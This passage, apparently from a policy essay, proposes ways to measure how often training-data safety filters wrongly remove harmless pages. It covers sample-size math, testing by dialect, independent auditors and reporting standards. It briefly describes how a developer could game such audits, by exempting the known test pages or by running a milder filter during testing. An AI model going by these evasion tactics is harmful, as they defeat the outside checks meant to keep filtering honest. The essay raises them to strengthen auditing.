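Outsiders can measure overblocking without seeing any dangerous text. They would collect harmless pages on a subject, as Kaiser's researchers did, and send them to the developer, who would run the filter and report which pages it removed. If the filter wrongly removes a fraction $q$ of such pages, the chance that it removes none of $n$ pages is $(1-q)^n$, which falls below 5% once $n$ is about $3/q$. So 300 pages without a mistake are good evidence that the error rate is under 1%. Testing 20 subjects or groups this way would take 6,000 pages, which a classifier can score quickly and cheaply, and would not require training a model.

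This test would also detect errors that affect small groups, such as speakers of African American English or writers on gay and lesbian life, which random samples of the discarded pages can easily miss. People, rather than a dialect model, would need to identify which pages belong to the group. The testers would also have to keep the pages secret until the test and use new ones each time, or a developer could exempt them from the filter. A developer could cheat more simply by running a milder filter for the test than for the real corpus.

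Ruling that out takes an auditor with access to the developer's systems, who can confirm that the tested filter is the one that processed the training data. An auditor bound to secrecy could also read the dangerous pages that the filter removed and look for others that it missed, which no public test can safely do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 GovAI paper, argues that assessments embedded in a company can more deeply and flexibly examine risks that depend on its internal systems and practices. But the public has to trust the auditor. If the developer chooses and pays for the audit and can veto its findings, people have little more reason to believe the result than they had to believe N2H2.

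An auditor could publish a filter's error rates without publishing the documents behind them. GovAI already has a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. A similar standard for filters might include the share of the corpus removed, the precision on a random sample, and the share of harmless pages lost in each subject and dialect tested. None of these figures would help anyone build a weapon, and a developer that keeps its discarded documents could calculate the figures at a small fraction of the cost of training a model.
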